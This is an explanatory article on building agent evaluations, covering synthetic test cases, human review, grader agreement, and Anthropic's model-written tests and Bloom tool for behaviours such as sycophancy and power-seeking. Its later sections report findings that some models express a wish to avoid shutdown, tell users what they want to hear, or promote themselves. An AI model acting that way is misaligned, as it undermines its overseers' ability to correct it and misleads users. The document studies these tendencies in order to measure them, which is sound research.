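# Human review and synthetic test data in the evaluation of AI agents

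## How an agent test is built, and where people and generated data come in

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps by calling tools, running code or talking to a user. Developers test an agent by giving it tasks and counting its successes. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) describes the same pattern for all AI evaluations: the system is given tasks, something checks its answers or actions, and it receives a score. For a model that only answers questions, a list of questions with correct answers may be enough. An agent also changes things outside the conversation, such as a booking or a file, so its test must include things it can change and often someone it can talk to.

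Writing all of this by hand is slow, and developers now leave much of it to language models. A model can write the task, invent the records, play the customer and grade the result. A synthetic test case is a task, or part of one, that a language model wrote. In human review, people write, approve, correct or label tasks, runs and verdicts. How much the final score can be trusted depends on which parts a model supplied and which parts a person reviewed.

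### One task in five parts

In an invented example, an online shop's support agent handles orders by chat. A customer, Dana, ordered a $38 desk lamp by mistake, paid with a gift card and wants to cancel. The shop's rules follow the retail policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The agent may cancel an order only while its status is "pending", and it must first get the order number, a reason and an explicit yes from the customer. A gift-card refund arrives at once, and any other refund takes five to seven business days.

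The request is a short brief, never shown to the agent, that describes who Dana is, what she wants and what she knows. The task's author also records the reference answer, the outcome that counts as correct: the lamp order is cancelled, $38 goes back on the gift card, and every other record is unchanged. A model can write both the brief and the answer from the shop's rulebook. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) used a pipeline called IntellAgent to do this. It splits a policy into procedures (such as cancelling a reservation), estimates which rules are likely to come up together, samples a few of them, and generates a matching scenario and expected behaviour.

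A person can check that the brief allows only one correct ending. If Dana has two pending lamp orders and the brief leaves open which one she means, a competent agent may cancel the "wrong" one and fail. Yao and colleagues wrote their briefs by hand, tried an agent on each, and reworded the brief until they saw no ambiguity. When they read 40 failed runs of one agent, they still traced 4 to typos or ambiguity in the briefs. A person also needs to check the reference answer. Koren and colleagues found generated answers that skipped the customer's confirmation before an action, a step the lamp task depends on.

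The starting database holds Dana's profile and her order, plus enough other customers and orders that the agent has to search. Models are well suited to generating these records in bulk. For *τ-bench*, people designed the database layout, tools and rules. GPT-4 then wrote most of the code that filled the database, and people fixed its minor bugs. The resulting retail shop had 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The records still need to be checked against the brief, which requires that the lamp order exist, belong to Dana and still be pending. Software can do some of this checking. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) presents 555 tasks on synthetic business records from the software company Salesforce. Its validation step confirms that every tool a task mentions exists and that a reference solution can reach the required end state from a fresh database.

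The test also needs a customer to answer the agent's questions, such as a request for the order number. A fixed script would soon fail because Dana's next line depends on what the agent has just asked. Both *τ-bench* and *CRM-Agent-Bench* therefore use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer using the brief and the conversation so far, but not the agent's tool calls. A person can read the dialogue and look for places where the simulated Dana departs from her brief or behaves as no customer would. Yao and colleagues describe a simulated customer who accepted a lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking its features. They add that real customers can be just as careless, so this one may not have needed fixing.

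During the run, the agent identifies Dana, looks up the order, explains the refund, waits for a yes and calls the cancellation tool. The full record of messages, tool calls, tool results and final output is called the trajectory. The agent under test produces most of it, although in some tests a model also imitates the tools. Because a model's output varies between attempts, testers usually repeat each task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts, which would succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time. People read the trajectories because a failed run can mean either that the agent made a mistake or that the test rejected a valid solution.

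The grader that gives the verdict may be a program, a person or a model judge (a language model that grades). Anthropic rates programs as fast, cheap and reproducible, but notes that they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Model judges can handle open-ended answers but need calibration against people. Human judgement is the standard, but it is also the slowest and most expensive option. A program is enough for Dana's task. It compares the final database with the reference answer and searches the agent's messages for any information the customer had to receive, as in *τ-bench*.

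The database comparison matters because an agent can give the right reply after taking the wrong action. Banerjee and colleagues show a run in which an agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. The run passed the checks on the reply, the tool calls and their order, and failed only the database check, because the customer's loyalty balance was 310 points instead of 155. Across sixteen systems, 650 runs passed the reply check but failed the full set of checks, an average of about 41 per system.

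Comparing databases can also miss failures. An agent that cancels Dana's lamp order without waiting for her to confirm breaks the shop's rule but still leaves the database correct, a weakness Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own grader. This is a false pass, a bad run graded as a success. A false fail is a good run graded as a failure. Both kinds of error directly affect the agent's score.

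### Why teams generate tests, and why they keep people

Teams usually turn to synthetic tests because real data are sensitive, proprietary or too sparse, especially before deployment, according to *SynAE* (Wang, Maddi and colleagues, 2026). A shop that has not yet launched its agent, for example, has no conversations to test it on, and the logs it collects after launch contain names, addresses and payment details. Synthetic tests can also cover rare situations. A customer may try to cancel someone else's order only once in several thousand chats, but a model can write fifty such cases in an afternoon. Evidently AI's *Why synthetic data?*, documentation from a vendor of evaluation software, recommends generated data for such edge cases and for hostile inputs, but acknowledges that it does not replace real data or tests designed by experts.

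The work of building tests by hand is another reason to generate them. Koren and colleagues point out that each test domain takes subject expertise, scenario design, simulated tools and databases, and a specification of the right behaviour. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a 40-task test of two add-on skills for the coding agent Claude Code, which was generated in one round and passed its quality checks within an hour. The checks compare the scores of models whose relative strength is known, and these came out in the expected order: 54% for Claude Opus 4.6, 62% for Opus 4.7 and 76% for Opus 4.8. Scores can come out in the expected order even if a fair number of tasks are broken. The paper presents the test as an illustrative demo and does not claim that every test made this way is valid.

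Public tests also wear out. Once tasks and solutions are on the web, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer that it was supposed to work out. The name for this is contamination. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, lists it among the flaws that audits have found in widely used agent tests, and *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) counts public answers among the ways to a high score that bypass the ability in question. Newly generated tasks avoid the problem until somebody publishes them. (Synthetic training data is something else: it consists of generated examples from which a model learns, whereas synthetic test data measures a model and should stay out of its training.)

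None of this settles what counts as success. If the lamp left the warehouse an hour before Dana wrote, the agent might refuse, offer a return or pass her to a colleague. If the rulebook doesn't cover the case, a model writing the test can only guess which of these the shop wants. Anthropic advises that the people closest to the product and its users should define success, and that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Its guide also describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the reference answer, but the grader failed it. Whether that run should pass is a business decision for the airline.

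Even researchers who automate test construction leave people to decide which behaviours to measure. *EvalBuilder* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has agents build cheap substitutes for expensive tests but assigns that choice to human experts. In its experiments, an existing test supplies the target, so people have made the choice before the agent starts. Steunebrink goes further and wants domain experts to write the tasks, or at least specify them.

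### Four meanings of "reliable"

A team that calls its generated test set reliable may be making any of four claims. The first is item validity, which means that the tasks are clear, solvable and correctly labelled. The second is that agents find the set as hard as the real work. The third is ranking agreement, which means that the set ranks agents in the same order as the real work does. The fourth is about coverage, the share of what happens in real use that the set contains.

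Wang and colleagues measure these properties separately, and one of their experiments shows why. As they filled a test set with more and more copies of a single task, the tasks still resembled real ones almost perfectly, but the set covered less and less of the real data.

The invented shop can have the same problem without copying anything. Say it generates 100 tasks, and in each one a customer with a single pending order gives the order number and asks to cancel. Reviewers read all 100 and find no faults, so item validity is perfect. But only 300 of the shop's last 1,000 real requests were cancellations, and many of those were for parcels already on their way. The other 700 were returns, exchanges and changes of address. The shop tests four agents on the generated set, and staff grade the same agents on a sample of real requests.

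| Agent | Success on real requests | Success on generated set | Rank, real | Rank, generated | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 95% | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 70% | 94% | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 61% | 97% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 52% | 98% | 4 | 1 | 9 |

Agents score about 31 points too high on the generated set on average, and the set covers less than a third of what customers ask for. The worst agent, Agent D, also gets the highest score. It cancels whatever anyone asks it to cancel, which is always right in the generated tasks but often wrong in the shop. Agents A and B check first, and they occasionally fail a task by asking an unnecessary question. A reviewer who reads the tasks one by one will not find these problems, because each task is fine on its own.

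### Measuring agreement

Spearman correlation puts a number on ranking agreement. Rank the agents on each test, take the difference between each agent's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. With n agents and no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)).

For the four agents above, the sum is 18, so the result is 1 − 108/60 = −0.8. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the exact reverse of the other.

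The measure compares only the order of the agents and ignores their scores. If the generated set had given the four agents 98%, 90%, 81% and 72%, the correlation would be 1 even though every score was 20 points too high. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues also report the average error in the scores. When there are few agents, a small change in their order can also change the correlation a lot. With four agents, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.8. Even a real test can rank systems differently each time it is run. When Banerjee and colleagues ran the same sixteen systems three times on the same 555 tasks, the correlations between rounds lay between 0.869 and 0.934, because systems with similar scores kept changing places. A correlation of 0.9 between such a test and a generated imitation may therefore be about as high as anyone can expect.

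Agreement between graders is calculated differently because graders sort runs into passes and failures. Suppose a person and a model judge both grade the same 100 runs.

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Person: pass | 84 | 6 |
| Person: fail | 6 | 4 |

Percent agreement is the share of runs on which the person and the judge give the same verdict. Here both passed 84 runs and both failed 4, so agreement is 88%, even though the judge passed 6 of the 10 runs that the person failed. A judge that passed every run without reading it would reach 90%.

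Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, allows for this by subtracting the agreement that two graders would reach by chance. Each grader passes 90% of the runs. If they handed out those verdicts at random, they would both pass a run 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, which makes 82% chance agreement. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the most that was possible:

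(0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give, so the judge that passes everything gets 0. If the person and the judge had each passed half of the runs and still agreed on 88%, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. So 88% agreement can come from a fairly good judge or a poor one, depending on how many runs pass. Neither figure shows whether the judge errs towards passing or failing runs, so someone has to count the false passes and false fails. The same sample of human verdicts can then help to correct the judge's overall score.

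## How teams that build agents combine generated tests with human review

Companies seldom publish how they test their agents, so much of what outsiders know about ordinary practice comes from asking the people who build them. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. They kept the 86 survey responses about agents in production or in a pilot.

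Every survey question was optional, and only 31 of these respondents answered the one about evaluation, where they could select several methods. People checked the output of 23 of the 31 systems (74%), models checked 16 (52%), and fixed rules checked 13 (42%). Twelve of the 16 systems checked by models were also checked by people. The sample was not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their own networks and at events for agent builders. Even in a random sample of 31, the 74% figure would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

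They write that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but their question can't show that human evaluation was the primary method. It asked for every method in the system that gave respondents confidence in its output, not which mattered most. The human options ranged from expert review to red teaming, in which people try to make the system fail. Some of the human evaluation is supervision of a live agent and has little to do with testing. At one company in the interviews, for example, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer carries it out.

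Pan and colleagues found that 15 of the 20 teams they interviewed had no benchmark, meaning a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the agent. Of the other five, one wrote a set from scratch with expert labels, and four assembled theirs from material such as logs, support tickets and existing test cases. Two teams in fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling their own. Feedback can also be slow. A team whose agent handles insurance claims may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval. Pan and colleagues mention synthetic data as an opportunity but don't say how many teams use it.

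### Two guides and where they differ

In its guide, Anthropic argues that many such teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds of tasks, when 20 to 50 simple ones from real failures would be enough. A small set works because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects, which are easy to detect. A team can begin with whatever it already checks by hand before a release, then go through its bug tracker and support queue. Each task should have a reference solution that passes all the graders, to prove that the task is solvable. The set should also include cases where a behaviour would be wrong. When Anthropic tested web search in Claude.ai, it wrote some questions that needed a search and others that the model should answer from memory, since testing only the first kind could produce an agent that searches for almost everything.

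Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published Ghosh's guide in November 2026. The guide starts with a public task and rebuilds it in eight steps, according to a Korean summary, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026). The agent must fit curves to the peaks in graphene's Raman spectrum, a pattern of scattered light that scientists can use to estimate how many defects the material has. The test set has eight synthetic spectra, and each model gets three attempts at each. A script that read off the peak heights without fitting any curves got the expected defect ratio on all eight. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide adds a check on the fitted values of each peak.

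This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's advice to grade what an agent produced, not the steps it took, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designers did not foresee. Anthropic also advises making graders that an agent can't cheat, and the spectra show that checking only the final number may not be enough for that. Test designers can follow both pieces of advice by requiring the fitted values as part of the output.

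The guides are also written for different readers. Anthropic writes mainly for product teams, whose tests should reflect how their own users behave. Ghosh wants methods, code and data to be public so that outsiders can scrutinise them, and argues that reusing existing tasks leaves more time for domain expertise and validation. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, recommends Ghosh's guide to people who are choosing what their test should claim, reporting its uncertainty or deciding which parts to make public. A shop with a refund agent has little reason to publish its tasks, and a public test can't supply examples of its own agent's failures. A research group that wants others to believe a claim about a model needs openness much more.

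### One round of the cycle

Suppose the online shop from the lamp example builds a second agent that handles only refunds. The team has no real failures to draw on before launch, so it starts by listing what can vary: five types of request, four customer account states and three customer manners (brief, vague and angry).

*Generating Evals with WIQD* (Levert, 2026) describes a tool that reads an agent's manifest, the file that declares its instructions, data sources and actions, and proposes tests for each entry. In the demonstration, a company policy assistant must cite a source for every factual claim, refuse questions about pay and ask for confirmation before it opens a support ticket. People still decide what counts as good, and whether to fix the agent or relax the standard when a test fails. The tool can only propose tests for what somebody put in the manifest.

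The refund team's list gives 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. For each one, a model writes a brief, a set of records and a reference answer, which a member of the support staff then reviews. This table shows how many of the three manners remain in each cell after the review.

| Request | Order delivered last week | Order still on its way | Order already refunded | Account locked after a fraud alert |
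|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item arrived damaged | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Parcel never arrived | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Item no longer wanted | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Charged twice | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Where is my refund? | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The reviewer removes nine cases that make no sense, in which a customer reports damage to a lamp that is still being delivered or chases a refund that nobody has requested. They also remove ten repetitive cases about locked accounts. Only the fraud team may deal with these accounts, so the right outcome is always to hand the customer over. The reviewer keeps only the angry version of each request because it puts the agent under the most pressure to give way. That leaves 41 cases.

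The reviewer also corrects three answers. When a customer says that a parcel never came but it is marked as delivered, the model's reference answer is to refuse. In practice, the shop opens an enquiry with the carrier, though its written policy does not mention this.

Another problem is that only 12 of the 41 cases call for a refund. These are the damaged, unwanted and double-charged items in the first column, and the double charges on parcels still in transit. An agent that never issued a refund but did everything else correctly would pass the other 29 cases, or 71% of the total. The team could write more cases in which a refund is due, but for now it reports results for refund and non-refund cases separately.

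The agent then attempts each case three times with a simulated user as the customer, for 123 runs in total. Next, the team reads the failures. In one, the agent refunded a broken vase correctly but entered the reason as "arrived broken", while the grader accepted only "damaged". Real tests have had the same kind of fault. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. A researcher at Anthropic found several problems, including that the grader rejected answers such as 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed these problems and used a less restrictive setup, the model scored 95%.

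An agent can also fail for a different reason than the task suggests. In Hugging Face's spectrum test, the open model gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times. It left no result file in 11 of those runs and produced a bad fit in the other two. The score counts all 13 failures alike, and the difference was visible only in the trajectories. *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?*, a page on the consultant Hamel Husain's website, recommends recording the first thing that went wrong in each failed run. Once a team knows which workflows fail most often, it can test single steps, such as whether the agent picked the right tool.

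Someone should also read the runs that passed. *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, published by the evaluation software vendor Arize, describes how an Anthropic employee named Buleandra was about to report a large improvement in a newer model. The trajectories showed that the model had started adding a limit to its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Much of the improvement disappeared after Buleandra fixed the defect. In the refund test, a reviewer finds a passed run in which the agent promised the customer the money "by tomorrow". The database was correct, but the shop's card refunds take five to seven business days.

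This last run reveals a criterion the team had not thought of: the agent must state the right waiting time. A program can't easily check that in free text, so the team uses a model judge. Anthropic suggests using a separate judge for each quality, giving it clear written criteria, and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the evidence. Steunebrink recommends trying the criteria out on human judges first. The support staff then label a sample of runs and compare their verdicts with the model judge's.

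Sources disagree somewhat about how much people should do after this. Anthropic considers occasional human review sufficient once the system is robust. The teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews that used model judges kept people involved all the time. The judge gave each response a confidence score, experts reviewed the uncertain ones, and some teams also sent experts a random share of the confident ones, which can catch cases where the judge is confidently wrong. Husain and Shankar, who have advised more than 50 companies, complain in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* (2026) that evaluation tools push teams towards full automation and generic measures before anyone has looked at the data.

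After launch, the refund agent makes a mistake that none of the 41 cases could have caught. A customer returns a $60 chair bought with $38 from a gift card and $22 from a credit card, and the agent refunds the whole $60 to the credit card. Every order in the grid was paid for with a single card. Generating more cases from the same grid would not have helped, because the team had never listed payment as something that varies. The team now turns the incident into a task and adds two payment methods, gift card and split payment. These matter only in the 12 cases where money moves, so they add 24 cases to the set. Cases that the agent now passes every time stay in the set as regression tests, which show whether a later change has broken something that used to work.

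### Criteria that change during grading

The refund team wrote its rule about waiting times only after reading a run that broke it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this pattern "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks. A model suggests criteria, and the developer edits them. EvalGen then generates several versions of a check for each criterion, some as code and some as instructions for a model judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the versions that agree best with those marks.

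In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine practitioners evaluated a model's attempts to pick out the names of things mentioned in 100 tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two participants began with a rule that everything on the model's list must be a proper noun, and marked down any output that broke it. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted the rule to require only that most items be proper nouns. One participant sometimes marked an output as bad without believing that it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

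The two people who graded some outputs before choosing any criteria found this useful, and one of them discovered rules that were missing from the instructions to the model. People who graded first still revised their criteria later, and some went back to change old grades. When asked on a scale of 1 to 7 whether the finished checks matched their grades, the nine people gave answers from 1 to 6, with a median of 4.

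Shankar and colleagues conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before people have judged some outputs. People write rules by imagining how outputs will differ, but real outputs also differ in ways they didn't imagine. When most outputs break a seemingly clear rule like "all proper nouns" with one harmless exception, the grader has to decide whether the rule was meant to exclude them. A new model or a changed prompt produces different outputs and can reopen the question. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently agree on it. Because grading reveals problems with the criteria, a team can usually meet that standard only after a round of it.

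The evidence for so general a claim is thin. Nine people worked on a task that the researchers supplied, and some of the drift may have come from people getting to know the task. Support staff who have handled refunds for years might change their minds less. Some criteria barely drift, such as whether the refund reached the right card. The finding matters most for qualities such as tone and clarity, which teams tend to leave to model judges.

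Later papers have mostly built on the idea without repeating the experiment. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) takes criteria drift as its starting point and presents a scoring tool called Attune, noting that many other tools still make users state their criteria up front. *RubricCraft* (2026) tries to automate the discovery of criteria. It has a model attempt a task several times and derives criteria from the differences between the attempts instead of from a user's grades. That should turn up differences nobody had thought of, but a person still has to decide which ones matter.

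In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), human evaluators' standards drifted from one round to the next, and the evaluators disagreed with each other. They merged separate criteria into a few overall impressions, and an answer's length and number of references swayed them even when its quality was doubtful. A reviewer whose standard has changed may have learned something about the task, or may just be grading less carefully. A team can tell which by requiring reviewers to record each change and the run that prompted it.

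Changing the rubric also makes earlier labels out of date. If the refund team adds its rule about waiting times after labelling 30 runs, some runs labelled "pass" will fail under the new rule, and a judge that applies it correctly will seem to disagree with people. The team has to relabel the 30 runs before it can measure the judge. It can then keep the rubric fixed while it compares two versions of the agent, and revisit it when a new model behaves in new ways.

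The judge may not follow the new wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations, kept the responses the same and reversed the meaning of each criterion, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with responses from the model Gemma and 32.2% with responses from LLaMA. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers checked them by hand. They may have missed a few faulty reversals, but these would hardly explain why so few verdicts changed.

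### Testing a judge with altered answers

Teams can test a judge by reversing the criterion, or by altering the answer and checking that the verdict changes only when it should. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes free software for the second method, built at RAND, an American research organisation. A model rewrites an existing answer so that it clearly breaks the rubric, which should flip the verdict. It also produces versions that should leave the verdict unchanged, by altering only the line breaks and spacing, paraphrasing the text, or making it longer or shorter with the same content. The software also sends the judge identical copies of an answer to check whether it grades them the same.

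An agent's trajectory is harder to alter, because a change to one message can contradict the next. One model plans a series of edits that either introduce a violation of the rubric or repair one. A second model makes the edits, while a third tracks what has changed. A fourth can check whether the finished trajectory passes or fails as intended. A person then sees the original and edited versions side by side and can accept the edited version, change it further or reject it.

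Dev and colleagues tried the software on three tests with single answers and on AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful requests. They accepted the altered single answers without edits. On AgentHarm, a person had to correct 14 of the 16 trajectories that the software had tried to make worse, but only 2 of the 16 it had tried to improve. Dev and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the safety training of GPT-4o, the model that altered the trajectories.

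They then ran four judge models on the reviewed trajectories.

| Judge | Caught the added violation | Accepted the repaired trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

Claude Opus 4.5 gave the most false passes and Gemini 2.5 Pro the most false fails, but each judged 26 of the 32 trajectories (81%) correctly. The kind of error could matter for the refund agent, since a false pass may let a costly mistake through, while a false fail only wastes a reviewer's time. However, only three trajectories separate Opus from the others in the first column, and the order might change with another 16.

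The judges did worse on some single answers. On FORTRESS, a test of resistance to misuse, they changed their verdict on only half of the answers altered to break the rubric. On HarmBench, another safety test, they gave the expected verdict 72% of the time after a paraphrase, but only 50% to 62% after a change of spacing or line breaks. On FORTRESS, paraphrases lowered accuracy more than these formatting changes did. Grading school essays from 1 to 6 was hardest, and each judge averaged between 37% and 53% across those tests. However, on essays written to match a particular grade, the judges were off by less than half a point on average. Most of these tests had only ten samples, so a single answer can move a judge's result by ten percentage points.

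The refund team can use the same method on its own judge. It takes a run in which the agent correctly said "five to seven business days", has a model change this to "by tomorrow", and checks that the judge now fails the run. Then it rewords the original sentence without changing the waiting time and checks that the judge still passes the run. A person needs to read both edited versions before the judge grades them, because a faulty edit would look like the judge's mistake.

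## Anthropic's generated tests of model behaviour, from 2022 to Bloom

The refund team tests whether its agent does a job correctly. The companies that train the underlying models also want to test for tendencies, such as flattering people or resisting being switched off. A program can't detect these tendencies by comparing two databases, and they may appear only in situations that nobody has thought to set up. Anthropic has used models to write tests for such tendencies since 2022.

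### The questions of 2022

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 datasets. Many consisted of questions with two possible answers, one of which matched a trait such as a desire for power. Typically, a model wrote many questions, and a model then checked the labels and filtered out weak questions. More complicated datasets took several rounds of writing and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the results as highly relevant and agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels. For some datasets, they agreed with the labels more often than they did for comparable questions written by people.

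The tests also showed that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them, which is known as sycophancy. Models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger wish to avoid being shut down.

The Advanced AI Risk part of the collection has about 24,500 multiple-choice questions on 16 traits. People wrote about a third and models wrote the rest, so the two sets can be compared. One question is whether the model will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without human help, and an eager yes counts as power-seeking.

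In 2024, another group of researchers audited these questions by giving the human-written and model-written versions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. If the two versions measure the same trait, a model should answer them similarly. But the share of answers that matched the trait differed between versions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku. In the worst case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

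To look for the cause, the researchers converted each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A simple classifier could then tell human-written from model-written questions 99% of the time, though the researchers could hardly tell them apart themselves when they read random samples. They also asked a model to give its most and least power-seeking answers to each question. When it couldn't produce both, the question was often confusing or mislabelled, or it triggered a refusal.

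Reading the questions revealed more obvious faults. Some answers had "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)" beside them. Some entries had answers but no question, and some questions appeared more than ten times. In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking sets, the whole answer key was inverted. If it was still inverted when the researchers measured Haiku's 88%, the real figure is 12%, and the gap shrinks from 63 points to 13.

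A model judge rated the human-written questions lower for quality than the model-written ones, with averages of 7.2 and 8.1 out of 10. When the researchers generated new questions with a more recent model, the gap in answers fell to two or three points, but only after they had told the model which topics the human-written questions covered. Much of the original gap may therefore have come from people and models choosing different topics for questions about power.

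The crowdworkers' checks were poorly suited to finding most of these faults. People who check items one by one are unlikely to notice duplicates or lopsided topics, like the gaps in the shop's 100 cancellation tasks. A printed hint makes it easier to agree with the label, so it could raise the agreement rate. Checking only a sample can also miss rare faults. If 1% of questions contain a hint, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 37% chance of seeing none. The inverted keys are harder to explain, because a label check should catch them. Perhaps they got into the files after the crowdworkers had finished.

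Even a flawless question of this kind tests only what a model says about itself. A model that denies any interest in power may still take more access than it needs during a task.

### Bloom's four stages

Bloom, which Anthropic released as free software in December 2025, tests models in conversations and simulated work. Models run all four of its stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, *Bloom*, 2025). One of the behaviours the team tested was "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's delusions instead of bringing the user back to reality.

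A person starts by writing a seed, which is a file containing a definition of the behaviour, any example trajectories, and settings such as conversation length. For delusional sycophancy, the researchers supplied a definition and two real examples related to health, and set the length to five turns. Bloom can write different scenarios each time it runs, so the researchers advise publishing the seed with every result.

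In the first stage, understanding, a model reads the seed and writes a fuller account of the behaviour, including how it comes about and why it matters. The later stages reuse this account, so a misreading affects them too. Whoever wrote the seed can compare the account with what they meant.

The second stage, ideation, produces the scenarios. Each one describes the situation, the simulated user, the tools, the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and how the behaviour might appear. In one possible scenario, a user believes they can talk to their pet by telepathy. The person running the evaluation decides how many scenarios to generate and how varied they should be. At a diversity setting of 0.2, a set of 50 contains ten separate ideas, each with four variations. Someone has to read a few scenarios to find out whether they would elicit the intended behaviour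 or a different one.

In the third stage, rollout, a model acts out the scenario with the model under test, playing the user and any tools and adapting to the replies. The run ends when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit. The person chooses which model plays these parts, and can read sample runs for signs that the simulated user is pushing in a way no real user would.

In the last stage, judgement, a model judge scores each trajectory from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears, and also rates qualities such as realism. Another model then summarises the whole set. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of runs that score at least 7. The person can change this threshold, and has to check that the judge's scores match their own.

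Most of the human work comes before the full run, in a trial phase where a researcher generates a few samples and adjusts the seed. Gupta and colleagues call this the most hands-on part. They tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 runs for each pairing of model and behaviour, for a total of 19,200 runs. Reading them all at one minute per run would take 320 hours, and the whole project took only a few days.

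Bloom suits behaviours that take judgement to assess. Gupta and colleagues advise against using it to decide whether code works or a task was completed, because the judge may be unable to determine this. The shop would still need its database check to find out whether a refund had gone through.

### Ten altered models

Nobody knows how often a normal model encourages delusions, so Bloom's rate cannot be checked against a true one. Gupta and colleagues therefore made models whose behaviour they did know. They wrote ten hidden system prompts, each telling a Claude model to behave in an odd way, such as flattering users, becoming steadily more cheerful or defending the moral worth of objects. Bloom then tested each altered model and its normal counterpart in 50 runs, and the researchers repeated this three times. The models that acted out the scenarios and judged the results could not see the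 hidden prompt.

The altered model scored clearly higher than the normal model for nine of the ten behaviours, all except self-promotion. The researchers read the trajectories and found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. If they had looked only at the scores, the self-promotion result would have looked like a failure of the test.

This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a strong tendency. It is weaker evidence that Bloom can detect a slight one, because a model instructed to flatter people will probably do it often and openly. The researchers also used the same description of each behaviour to instruct the altered model and to seed the test. If a description of flattery left out some subtle form of it, the altered model might not show that form and the test might not cover it, but the two models would still be easy to separate. The experiment also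 doesn't establish that any particular rate is right. According to Bloom's summary of the emotional-bonding test, 40% of the normal model's runs reached a concerning level, but separating that model from a more extreme one doesn't confirm the 40%.

### Forty trajectories scored by hand

The second validation tested the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 trajectories by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and had 11 models score the same ones (12, according to their appendix). Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Opus and the human scorers agreed most at the two ends of the scale, which is useful because the elicitation rate depends only on whether a score reaches 7. The researchers read the few trajectories with major disagreement, some full of jargon and others borderline, and found no systematic error.

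Forty is a small number for a correlation. A correlation can't go above 1, so the uncertainty around 0.86 is lopsided, and the usual method is to work on a stretched scale and convert back at the end. On that scale, 0.86 becomes

½ × ln((1 + 0.86) / (1 − 0.86)) = 1.29,

and the standard error for a Spearman correlation is approximately

√((1 + 0.86² / 2) / (40 − 3)) = 0.19.

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from 0.92 to 1.67, which converts back to correlations of about 0.72 and 0.93. So the true correlation for Opus could be lower than the 0.75 measured for Sonnet, whose own interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.87.

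Choosing the best of 11 judges also tends to overstate the winner's correlation, because the highest result is probably due partly to chance. If all 11 had a true correlation of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the highest correlation in a sample of 40 would average about 0.88. The real effect is probably smaller, because the judges scored the same trajectories and would have shared some of their chance errors. Testing only Opus on a fresh set of hand-scored trajectories would remove the problem.

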